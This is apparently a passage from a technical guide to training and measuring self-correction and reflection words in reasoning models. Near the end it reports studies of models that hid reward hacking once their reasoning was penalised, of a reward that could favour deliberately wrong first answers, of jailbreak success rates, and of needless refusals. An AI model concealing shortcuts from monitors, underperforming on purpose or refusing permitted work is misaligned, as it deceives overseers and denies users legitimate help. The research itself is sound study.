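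How widely to use second attempts then depends on how many tokens they take. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, second attempts produced about one additional right answer per 6.5 tries in the most uncertain fifth and one per 17 in the rest. Assuming second attempts are roughly equally long in both groups, each additional right answer takes more than twice as many tokens outside the most uncertain fifth.

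## Choosing a starting model: where reflection words come from

Distilled models copy words like "Wait" from the traces they are trained on. The source is less obvious for other models. This matters when choosing a base model, because reinforcement learning may create self-checking from scratch or only strengthen what the base model already does.

### R1-Zero's "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* presents reinforcement learning as the source of reflection words. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base for 10,400 steps and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. In one solution from partway through training, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. The team took the sudden rise in the model's use of "wait" as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops such strategies by itself.

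DeepSeek-AI's evidence included a count of ten words, which *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists as "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose several-fold during training, but it wasn't adjusted for length, and R1-Zero's solutions grew steadily longer over the same period. "But" and "however" also have many uses that don't involve checking.

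The growing length isn't clear evidence of reflection either. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides each attempt's weight by its number of tokens. In the pencil example, each wrong attempt had a weight of about −0.6, so one of 300 tokens would get −0.002 per token and one of 3,000 tokens only −0.0002. Training discourages long wrong attempts less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with another adjustment that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. A small Qwen model's wrong answers then became much shorter, and its accuracy held up.

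Their more direct objection is that the base model already reflected. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning, on 500 mathematics questions and found a fair number of self-reflections. Answering a question about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflections didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy.

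DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that V3-Base's training data could also have unintentionally included outputs from models by OpenAI and others, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. So R1-Zero is a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can produce reflection in a model that has never seen it.

### Seeding a model with four habits

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, changed the starting model and measured the effect. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers are combined to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They looked for four habits in the models' solutions, illustrated here with invented lines about that puzzle.

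| Habit | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification | "8 × 4 is 32, which matches the target." |
| Backtracking | "30 × 4 is 120, far too high. I'll start with a subtraction instead." |
| Subgoal setting | "First I'll get a small number from 30 and 25." |
| Backward chaining | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8." |

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B both solved few puzzles at first. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen's solutions became much longer and more accurate around step 30, as it began to verify and backtrack more. Before training, Qwen already showed all four habits more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the habits more often than the 3B one, but still rarely backtracked.

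That comparison can't show that the habits made the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that used only specified habits. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these solutions at a time, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had.

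When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. When the examples paired either of the weakened habits with backtracking alone, that habit persisted. Whether training keeps a habit may therefore depend on which other habits the model has.

Two control datasets tested whether longer output was enough. One contained empty reasoning traces, and the other contained meaningless filler as long as the real examples. Llama stayed at roughly 30% to 35% after priming with either one. Priming Qwen with empty traces lowered its performance because the model stopped using the habits it already had.

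Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama only with examples that ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as when the examples ended in right answers. A failed attempt at Countdown can still contain correct arithmetic and sensible decisions to abandon an approach, and the reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers. The result suggests that the examples mattered because they showed the model how to search. It doesn't show that priming would work with examples whose checks are wrong, such as checks that accept an incorrect result.

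The habits didn't always stay visible. Late in training, Qwen moved from remarks like "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" to trying one combination after another without comment. A count of written checks would have fallen at that point, even though the model was still testing its answers.

### Can ordinary mathematics text do the same?

Examples written for Countdown might help a model only with Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried mathematical web pages. They used Qwen2.5-32B to sort the pages by whether they showed the four habits, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even in mathematical writing. They then had the same model rewrite the pages as questions, thoughts and answers, producing two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each. Llama matched Qwen on Countdown after training on the set rich in the habits, but improved little after training on the other.

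This is good evidence that mathematics text without the habits wasn't enough. The source of the habits is less clear. For the rich set, the researchers instructed Qwen2.5-32B to make sure the rewritten thoughts contained these habits, so Llama may have learned partly from a stronger model's way of reasoning and not just from what people wrote on the web.

Further training on mathematics text also helped the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original model on mathematics benchmarks but improved it much more after this extra training. Liu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, attribute the difference to mathematical knowledge. Both explanations could be right, because competition problems require knowledge that Countdown doesn't. But they didn't separate pages with the habits from pages without them, so their experiment doesn't distinguish between the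 two explanations.

### Tracing the word "wait"

Kou and colleagues (October 2026) asked, more narrowly, at which stage of training a model starts writing "wait". They counted the word in solutions to MATH-500 problems from 120 released or final models, along with checkpoints from earlier in training. They included every spelling and measured the rate per 1,000 tokens. A model counted as lacking the word if its rate was below 0.05, or once per 20,000 tokens.

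| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner 4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fine-tuning on traces | 82.0% → 93.0% | 0 → 1.56 |
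| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The word "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models without it, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18 runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it, and nearly all the remaining sentence openers of this kind were "however".

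Some of that accuracy gain probably isn't new reasoning ability. Three of the runs started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 16.9%, 35.8% or 43.0% on MATH-500 depending on the set-up. After zero-RL, the three runs scored between 75.6% and 79.8%. But Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the base model by giving it the bare question, and 0% by using DeepSeek's template. Much of the improvement from 16.9% may have come from learning to answer in the required format. The runs still show that a model can do well on MATH-500 without writing "wait", but a rise of 42.9 points overstates how much its reasoning improved.

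By contrast, 13 of 14 models acquired "wait" through fine-tuning on traces, starting from bases that lacked it. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The counts for traces and zero-RL seem to use different cut-offs, since the 13 models all wrote "wait" at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The contrast is just as clear with a shared cut-off. At 0.05, the counts would be 14 of 14 for traces and 1 of 18 for zero-RL, and at 0.5 they would be 13 of 14 and 0 of 18.

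OLMo-3 began using "wait" during mid-training, when the Allen Institute added reasoning traces to the data. The timing is consistent with the traces being the source, but it can't identify which documents were responsible. The earlier checkpoints also solved almost none of the problems, so they had few real solutions in which to write "wait". Among other recent base models, MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B wrote it more than four times per 1,000 tokens, and four Qwen3.5 bases wrote it between 0.93 and 1.96 times.

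### The run that did produce it

The one exception among the zero-RL runs was General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it about once in 3,400. Most of the trained model's uses were real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The word also appeared under other sampling settings, so it wasn't an accident of one test.

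Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model already had a weak tendency to write "wait". Qwen3's pre-training included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data, although it is unclear from Qwen's report whether this data included reasoning traces. Neither the training recipe nor the base model seems sufficient by itself. General-Reasoner's recipe produced no "wait" from two Qwen2.5 base models and only 0.04 per 1,000 tokens from Qwen3-14B. In Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and ended at 0.03. There was only one run of each kind, so chance could also have played a part.

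### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

When the base model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make it use the word much more often. In OLMo-3's RL-Zero run, the rate of "wait" peaked at 17.0 per 1,000 tokens before falling back to about 12. In an example from Kou and colleagues, three checkpoints solved the same problem in solutions of roughly similar length. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times, the step-700 checkpoint 16 times, and the final model 36 times. The base model used it to question results ("Wait, is that correct?"). The final model also used it to restate things that were already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1.").

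The form of the word changed as well. The share of uses written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and repetitions like "Wait, wait" became nearly twice as common. Sentences that opened with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this growth. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. After 400 steps, the model wrote "wait" 0.81 times as often as the base, compared with 1.58 times for the released run at the same step. A version with a small penalty gave an unclear result. Reinforcement learning also changed the rate little when it followed fine-tuning on traces, as in OLMo-3's Think models.

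These results suggest that reinforcement learning probably made R1-Zero use "wait" more often, much as it did with OLMo-3, since R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, already wrote the word sometimes. But Kou and colleagues measured neither R1-Zero nor V3-Base, and none of their zero-RL runs used a model larger than 32 billion parameters. Training at DeepSeek's scale might have a different effect.

### A word that training removed

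Kou and colleagues then tried to teach the word "wait" to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't use it, by fine-tuning the model on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The fine-tuned model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word didn't appear once in about 3.1 million tokens, and the model's accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The word still almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, even from responses that finished in time. They raised the limit because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the original limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training might simply have favoured short answers.

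They conclude that training penalised the marker itself. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because when they planted "Next," instead under the shorter limit, the model kept just 12% of its uses. Training may have removed much of the planted style in general, and "Wait," most thoroughly. Under the longer limit, the two versions ended at similar accuracies, 68.2% with "Wait," planted and 66.6% with "Next,", so "Wait," evidently wasn't needed for the gain.

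Gandhi and colleagues also trained their model on examples of reflection before reinforcement learning, but in their case reflection became more common during it. This may be because their examples showed how to leave a dead end, which is most of what solving Countdown requires. Kou and colleagues' traces were short and used "Wait," only to open sentences, and the model could solve many of the problems by working straight through. Reinforcement learning doesn't favor a word that doesn't lead to more right answers. Training on the same traces for both tasks would test this explanation, but no experiment has done so yet.

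### The word without the habit, and the habit without the word

Kou and colleagues' results show when models start to write "wait", not when they become able to reflect. Qwen2.5-3B verified and backtracked in Gandhi and colleagues' tests before any reinforcement learning, yet Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in the Qwen2.5 base models they measured, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter base model also rarely wrote the word, at 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and its later instruction-trained versions never did. But in Essential AI's tests, OLMo-2 could often name and fix an error when "Wait," was already in the text.

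A model can also learn to write "wait" before it learns to reconsider its reasoning. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 traces is enough to make "wait" common and to raise accuracy, but the word then coincides less closely with shifts to a high-confidence answer than it does after large-scale training. The fine-tuned model seems to have partly learned where "wait" usually appears in a trace, and only partly learned what to do next. In OLMo-3 just after mid-training, human annotators judged only 15 of 27 sampled uses of "wait" to be reflective.

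### What to check before training

The first step is to measure how well the base model already performs. It makes sense to test it on a few hundred problems with several prompt formats, including the question alone, and to use the best score as the baseline. Sampling eight answers per problem also shows whether the model ever gets a problem right. If it never does, reinforcement learning has no success to reward, as Liu and colleagues note.

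The same outputs show how often the model uses reflection words. The count should include every spelling of "wait" and alternatives such as "but" and "perhaps", which a search for "Wait," alone would miss in a model like Nemotron. It should also include only finished responses, generated with fixed sampling settings. At a lower temperature, OLMo-3's final RL-Zero model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit.

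A count of zero is only informative if the sample is large enough. If a word never appears in $N$ tokens, its true rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, assuming that occurrences are independent. Showing that "wait" appears less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 60,000 tokens (3 / 0.00005) without a single occurrence, or 100 solutions of 600 tokens each. The word tends to come in clusters, so a larger sample is safer.

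A test with planted errors measures whether the base model can correct itself, which a count of reflection words does not. If the model recovers only when "Wait," is added, fine-tuning on traces is the most reliable way to make it write out its checks unprompted. If only final accuracy matters, zero-RL may be enough, though the model may never write out its checks.

Published training data are also worth reading, because a base model trained on reasoning traces, as OLMo-3 was, can't be used to show that reinforcement learning created reflection. Anyone who wants visible checks in the finished model needs to keep counting reflection words during training, since 400 steps completely removed "wait" from a model that had been writing it about once every 130 tokens.

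## Training a model to correct its own errors

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't guarantee that a model will keep writing out checks of its work, so developers have tried more specific training signals. Some train the model to imitate successful corrections, some reward it for improving on its first answer, and some penalise reflection that uses tokens without helping.

### Learning from failed attempts

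Tsui shrank the blind spot by training on 5,306 traces from reasoning models. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead made training examples from a model's own failures. They used 3,000 hard mathematics problems and two of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

1. The model attempts each problem eight times, and a script checks the answers.
2. Software cuts each failed trace at the halfway point and throws away the second half.
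3. The model continues five times from the half that remains.
4. Continuations that reach the right answer go into the training set.
5. The model learns to produce the continuation. It sees the first half as context, but training doesn't make that half more likely.

For example, if the first half of a failed trace contained "17 × 24 = 398", a continuation that reached 408 would become a training example.

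The control was ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of traces, 6,000, all of which ended correctly without any restart. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reflective Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.0% | 54.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 36.5% |
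| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Models trained on recovery examples scored higher on every test than models given ordinary fine-tuning, but usually by only one to three points. On Minerva, ordinary fine-tuning produced 9.1 of the 10.2 points gained.

Chen and colleagues place more emphasis on how the methods respond to additional training data. When they increased the training set from 8,000 to 10,000 traces, the AIME 2025 score for ordinary fine-tuning fell from 35.3% to 30.0%, while Reflective Recovery reached 43.3%. However, the 43.3% result needed a second round of examples, made by restarting from failed recoveries. With only first-round examples, Reflective Recovery also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%, over the same increase in data.

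It's also unclear how many of the examples show a recovery. The filter checks the final answer but not whether the first half contains a mistake. If the mistake came in the second half, the example only shows the model finishing a sound solution. Cutting at three-quarters of the trace should include more of the mistakes, but it did worse than the halfway cut on five of seven tests and better on one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a late cut often leaves the model with reasoning too flawed to fix.

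The training changed how the model writes. On AIME 2024, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the control, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. The two models used phrases like "let me verify" about equally often.

### Learning to criticise an answer

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-critique fine-tuning (SCFT), which trains a model to review a complete answer. The model solves a problem, then is shown the problem and its own solution and asked to judge whether the solution is correct. The researchers keep the critiques that end in the right answer, whether the original solution was right or wrong, and fine-tune the model to write such critiques.

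This filter has a weakness similar to the one in Reflective Recovery. It also passes critiques that ignore the solution and solve the problem from scratch.

SCFT raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on four tests from 58.5% to 61.7%. Training the model on the same number of its own correct solutions raised the score to 59.1%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained only half a percentage point from SCFT.

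The researchers also varied the mix of critiques. A mix of 1,000 critiques that fixed an error and 500 that confirmed a right answer gave the best average, 61.7%. The other six mixes scored between 60.2% and 60.8%, with no clear trend, so the two-to-one ratio may have scored highest by chance.

### Why models learn to leave the first answer alone

Google DeepMind had tested similar kinds of imitation in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer 500 mathematics problems twice. Between the attempts, they told the model that there might be an error in its solution and asked it to correct the error. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

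| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

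Imitating only successful corrections taught the model to change answers but not when to change them. When the other dataset also included pairs of right answers, the model never turned a wrong answer right or a right one wrong.

Another problem was that, as fine-tuning went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of earlier mistakes but worse at correcting its current ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues later found a similar gap with planted errors.

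Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded a correct second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer. On the training problems, it can earn full reward either by correcting a bad first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it. The reward doesn't favour the first strategy, even though only that one helps when the model's first attempt at a new problem is wrong.

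### SCoRe's two stages and its bonus

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) trains a model in two stages to discourage it from simply repeating its first answer. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and strongly penalises the model if its first attempt drifts from the original model's behaviour. Since the model can't improve its first answers much, it has to learn to correct them in the second attempt.

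The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total, leaving out a small penalty for drift, is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha (r_2 - r_1)$$

Kumar and colleagues say that $\alpha$ should ideally be larger than 1. The table uses $\alpha = 2$ as an illustration.

| Attempts at 17 × 24 | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
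|---|---|---|
| 398, then 408 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 2 × (1 − 0) = 3 |
| 408, then 408 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 × (1 − 1) = 2 |
| 408, then 398 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 2 × (0 − 1) = −1 |

Without the bonus, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns no more reward than changing a right answer to a wrong one, but with the bonus it earns 4 more. Any $\alpha$ above 1 also gives a wrong answer followed by a right one more reward than two right answers, which could in principle teach the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign of this in mathematics, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

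With full SCoRe, the second attempt was 4.4 points better than the first. This gain fell to 2.6 points without the bonus and 2.2 points without the first stage. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained only on single answers dropped from 61.8% on its first attempt to 59.4% on its second.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points. The original model lost 11.2 points of accuracy when it reviewed its answers, while the model trained with SCoRe gained 4.4. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong ones. The trained model also had fewer wrong first answers to fix, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% for the original model.

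In some settings, it is still better to use tokens on correcting solutions than on generating more of them. With 32 solutions per problem and a majority vote, accuracy rose by 10.5 points when half of the solutions were corrections of the other half, and by 7.4 points when all were new attempts. The researchers trained the model for only one round of correction, so later rounds might help less.

### Grading the reflection

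SCoRe's reward doesn't depend on what the model writes between its two answers. Wang and colleagues' second method, Reinforcement Learning with Effective Reflection Rewards (RLERR), scores this reflection. It starts from the SCFT model and trains it with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems, with eight attempts at each. A strong judge model, such as GPT-4o, scores the whole trace from 0 to 10.

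| Score | What the reflection does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Calls a right step wrong, or confirms a wrong one | "The product must end in 8, and 398 does." |
| 3–5 | Repeats the same reasoning, or notices an error without fixing it | "Something looks off here." |
| 6–8 | Finds an error and fixes it | "That makes 408, not 398." |
| 9–10 | Verifies the answer by another method, or breaks out of a loop | "24 × 10 is 240 and 24 × 7 is 168, so 408 is right." |

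A trace that reaches 408 and then rejects it would score at most 2, however long or careful it sounds. The scale has no score for a trace that gets everything right without checking, so it may encourage some unnecessary checking.

RLERR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 61.7% to 65.1%. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, from 48.7% to 57.0%, although the training problems were all mathematics. The score on MATH-500 barely changed.

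In the paper's formula, the judge's score is the only reward, but the experiments combine it with a reward for right answers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 stalled at around 42% to 44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both. The combined method scores 44.2% in the main results, so its advantage is probably much smaller than the peak suggests.

Wang and colleagues also had their models review another model's answers to the 30 AIME 2024 problems, seven of which were right. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter reviewer fixed one wrong answer and spoiled two correct ones. After SCFT it fixed four and spoiled one, and after RLERR it fixed nine and spoiled one, which brought the total correct to 15. Its reviewing improved a lot, but the same model solves about 19 of these problems when it starts from scratch, so wrong solutions could still mislead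 it even after this training.

### Penalising needless reflection

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, wanted their models to reflect less. They found that R1-Qwen models wrote more words like "wait" and "hmm" in wrong answers than in right ones, and trained the models with a penalty on both reflection words and length. The reward for an attempt is

$$r = C \left( 1 - \alpha_1 f(R) - \alpha_2 f(L) \right)$$

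Here $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $R$ is the number of reflection words, and $L$ is the length in tokens. The function $f$ compares $R$ and $L$ with their averages among right attempts at the same problem and turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average attempt. The two weights always add up to 0.2. The weight on reflection, $\alpha_1$, is 0.05 for up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more.

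If a right answer has 100 reflection words and is one standard deviation above average on both counts, $f$ is about 0.73 for each, and the reward is 1 − 0.15 × 0.73 − 0.05 × 0.73, or about 0.85. An average right answer gets 0.90. Because every right answer gets at least 0.80 and every wrong one gets 0, the model never gains by shortening an answer if doing so makes it wrong.

The weight on reflection increases with the number of reflection words in the model's attempt. Yu and colleagues present the weights as adapting to the problem's difficulty, with more room for reflection on complex problems, but an attempt with many reflection words gets a higher weight on reflection even when the problem is easy.

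Training used 40,000 mathematics problems and a relative of GRPO, chosen because GRPO can become unstable with length penalties. Across five mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 53% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 35% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

| Penalty (1.5-billion-parameter model) | Accuracy | Length |
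|---|---|---|
| Both, with changing weights | +5.8 points | −53.1% |
| Both, with fixed weights | +5.5 points | −47.5% |
| Reflection only | +5.6 points | −29.6% |
| Length only | +1.4 points | −58.1% |

The changing weights made little difference to accuracy. The penalties may explain none of the accuracy gain, since the comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning without them. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's developers trained the same starting model on the same collection of problems by rewarding right answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.0% to 40.2%. Yu and colleagues' penalised model rose from 30.0% to 34.2% under a tighter token limit. That limit may also have favoured the penalised model, because the original used an average of 12,256 of its roughly 16,000 tokens on these problems and must often have run out.

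A Llama-based R1 model gained 2.0 points on average but fell from 48.5% to 44.6% on AIME 2024, where self-correction is more likely to matter. None of these tests shows whether the trained models can still recover from a faulty start. Fan and colleagues found that a constant penalty on the same kinds of words during generation made recovery less likely, which gives some reason for concern.

### When training changes only the text

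When training rewards or penalises what a model writes, the model can often respond by changing only its writing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

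Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to words associated with shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

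If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 were undisclosed, compared with about 46 of the 126. The number the model disclosed would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, far less than the drop in vocabulary suggests.

Less direct pressure can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning traces described real attempts to solve the problem.

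Training on reflection carries the same risk. Yu and colleagues' penalty counts words from a list, so a model could keep its needless checks and introduce them with words not on the list, as Qwen3-32B did under NoWait. A model trained with RLERR could learn to write useless checks that the judge scores highly. SCoRe's bonus is safer in this respect because it depends only on the two answers, not on how the checks are worded.

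### Checks to run after training

A model may correct itself more often after training only because its first answers have become worse. When Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming problems, its second-attempt accuracy reached 64.6%, but its first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%. The fair comparison is with a model given the same data and amount of training, but without the training signal for self-correction.

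All the models must also be tested under the same settings. Before further training, the 7-billion-parameter R1 model scored 30.0% on AIME 2025 in Chen and colleagues' tests, 35.0% in Yu and colleagues' and 39.4% in Wang and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues' model scored 37.5% after training, which is lower than the score Wang and colleagues measured before training.

**Right-to-wrong flips.** With SCoRe, the share of correct first answers that the model changed to wrong ones on review fell from 30% to about 2%. But the review prompt was a neutral request to look for errors, and a model may behave differently when someone argues against its answer.

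Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B with SCoRe and then challenged them with other models' answers and reasoning. SCoRe improved their first answers, but they abandoned correct ones about as often as the same models without SCoRe training. Without it, Qwen abandoned between 17% and 61% of its correct answers, depending on the challenger, and Gemma between 25% and 83%.

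One method trains the model to answer, argue against its answer, judge that argument and answer again. The reward includes equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid correction. The total is at most 2.4 when the model stays right, 1.4 when it moves from wrong to right after a valid challenge, and 0.9 when it moves from right to wrong. Unlike SCoRe's bonus, this reward is never higher for starting with a wrong answer. Against 11 leading models, the Qwen and Gemma models trained this way gave up right answers less often than the conventionally trained versions, by averages of 25.3 and 36.1 points respectively.

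A good test therefore includes both valid and invalid challenges. If every challenge were invalid, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. The untrained Gemma model changed its answer too readily. It ended on the right answer in 93.2% of cases where it had been wrong and the challenger was right, but in only 25.1% of cases where it had been right and the challenger was wrong.

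**Transfer beyond mathematics.** Final accuracy often improves a little in other subjects. On programming problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points higher with Reflective Recovery than with ordinary fine-tuning. With Yu and colleagues' penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and its responses were 41% shorter.

These scores don't show whether the model corrects more of its mistakes in those subjects or makes fewer in the first place. To find out, a developer can record the model's first and second answers to programming or science questions before and after training, and count how many change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

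## Making a model question a harmful line of reasoning

Arithmetic, programming and science questions have right answers, but when a request is harmful, the mistake to catch is that the model has started to help. The nearest equivalent of self-correction is for a model that has begun to plan a harmful answer to stop and refuse.

A plain cue to think again doesn't seem to carry over to harmful reasoning. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried short phrases on reasoning models that accept images. A separate model scored each reasoning step for safety, and the software rejected any step that scored too low and added a phrase. "Wait, think again" mostly failed to redirect harmful reasoning, while "Wait, think safely" worked. On one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety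 training, the second phrase cut the attack success rate against R1-Onevision from 69.1% to 5.7%. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test hardly changed. Intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually enough.

The researchers chose the phrase using examples from the same four benchmarks they report, which may make it look somewhat more effective than it is. A separate model also decided when to intervene, so this is closer to outside feedback than to self-correction. Still, it makes sense that "think again" failed. A model that rechecks 398 can find a contradiction, but every step of a harmful plan may be accurate, leaving no error to find.

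### What counts as a mistake

No answer key exists for judging conduct, so researchers rely on judge models, and their definitions of harm differ. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, gave R1-Qwen 7B a harmfulness score of 49.2% on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, judged about 64% of the same model's answers unsafe. *SAFEPATH* used 60 of the prompts and a rubric that also considers how specific and convincing an answer is, while the other paper used all 313 and assessed only whether each answer was safe.

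Refusing a harmless request is also a mistake, and people disagree about which requests are harmless. A needless refusal is like a right answer that a review makes wrong. In mathematics, accuracy counts the errors a review introduces and the errors it misses equally. With harmful requests, whether one dangerous answer matters more than many needless refusals depends on the request.

Needless refusals are common after safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports them in most of the models it covers and, to a lesser extent, with its own method.

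### A safety phrase at the start of the trace

SAFEPATH fine-tunes a model to start its reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. The training covers only those eight tokens, and the model writes the rest of the trace on its own. Jeung and colleagues trained R1-Qwen 7B on 400 harmful prompts for about four minutes, and R1-Llama 8B on 40 harmful prompts and 40 math problems for 90 seconds.

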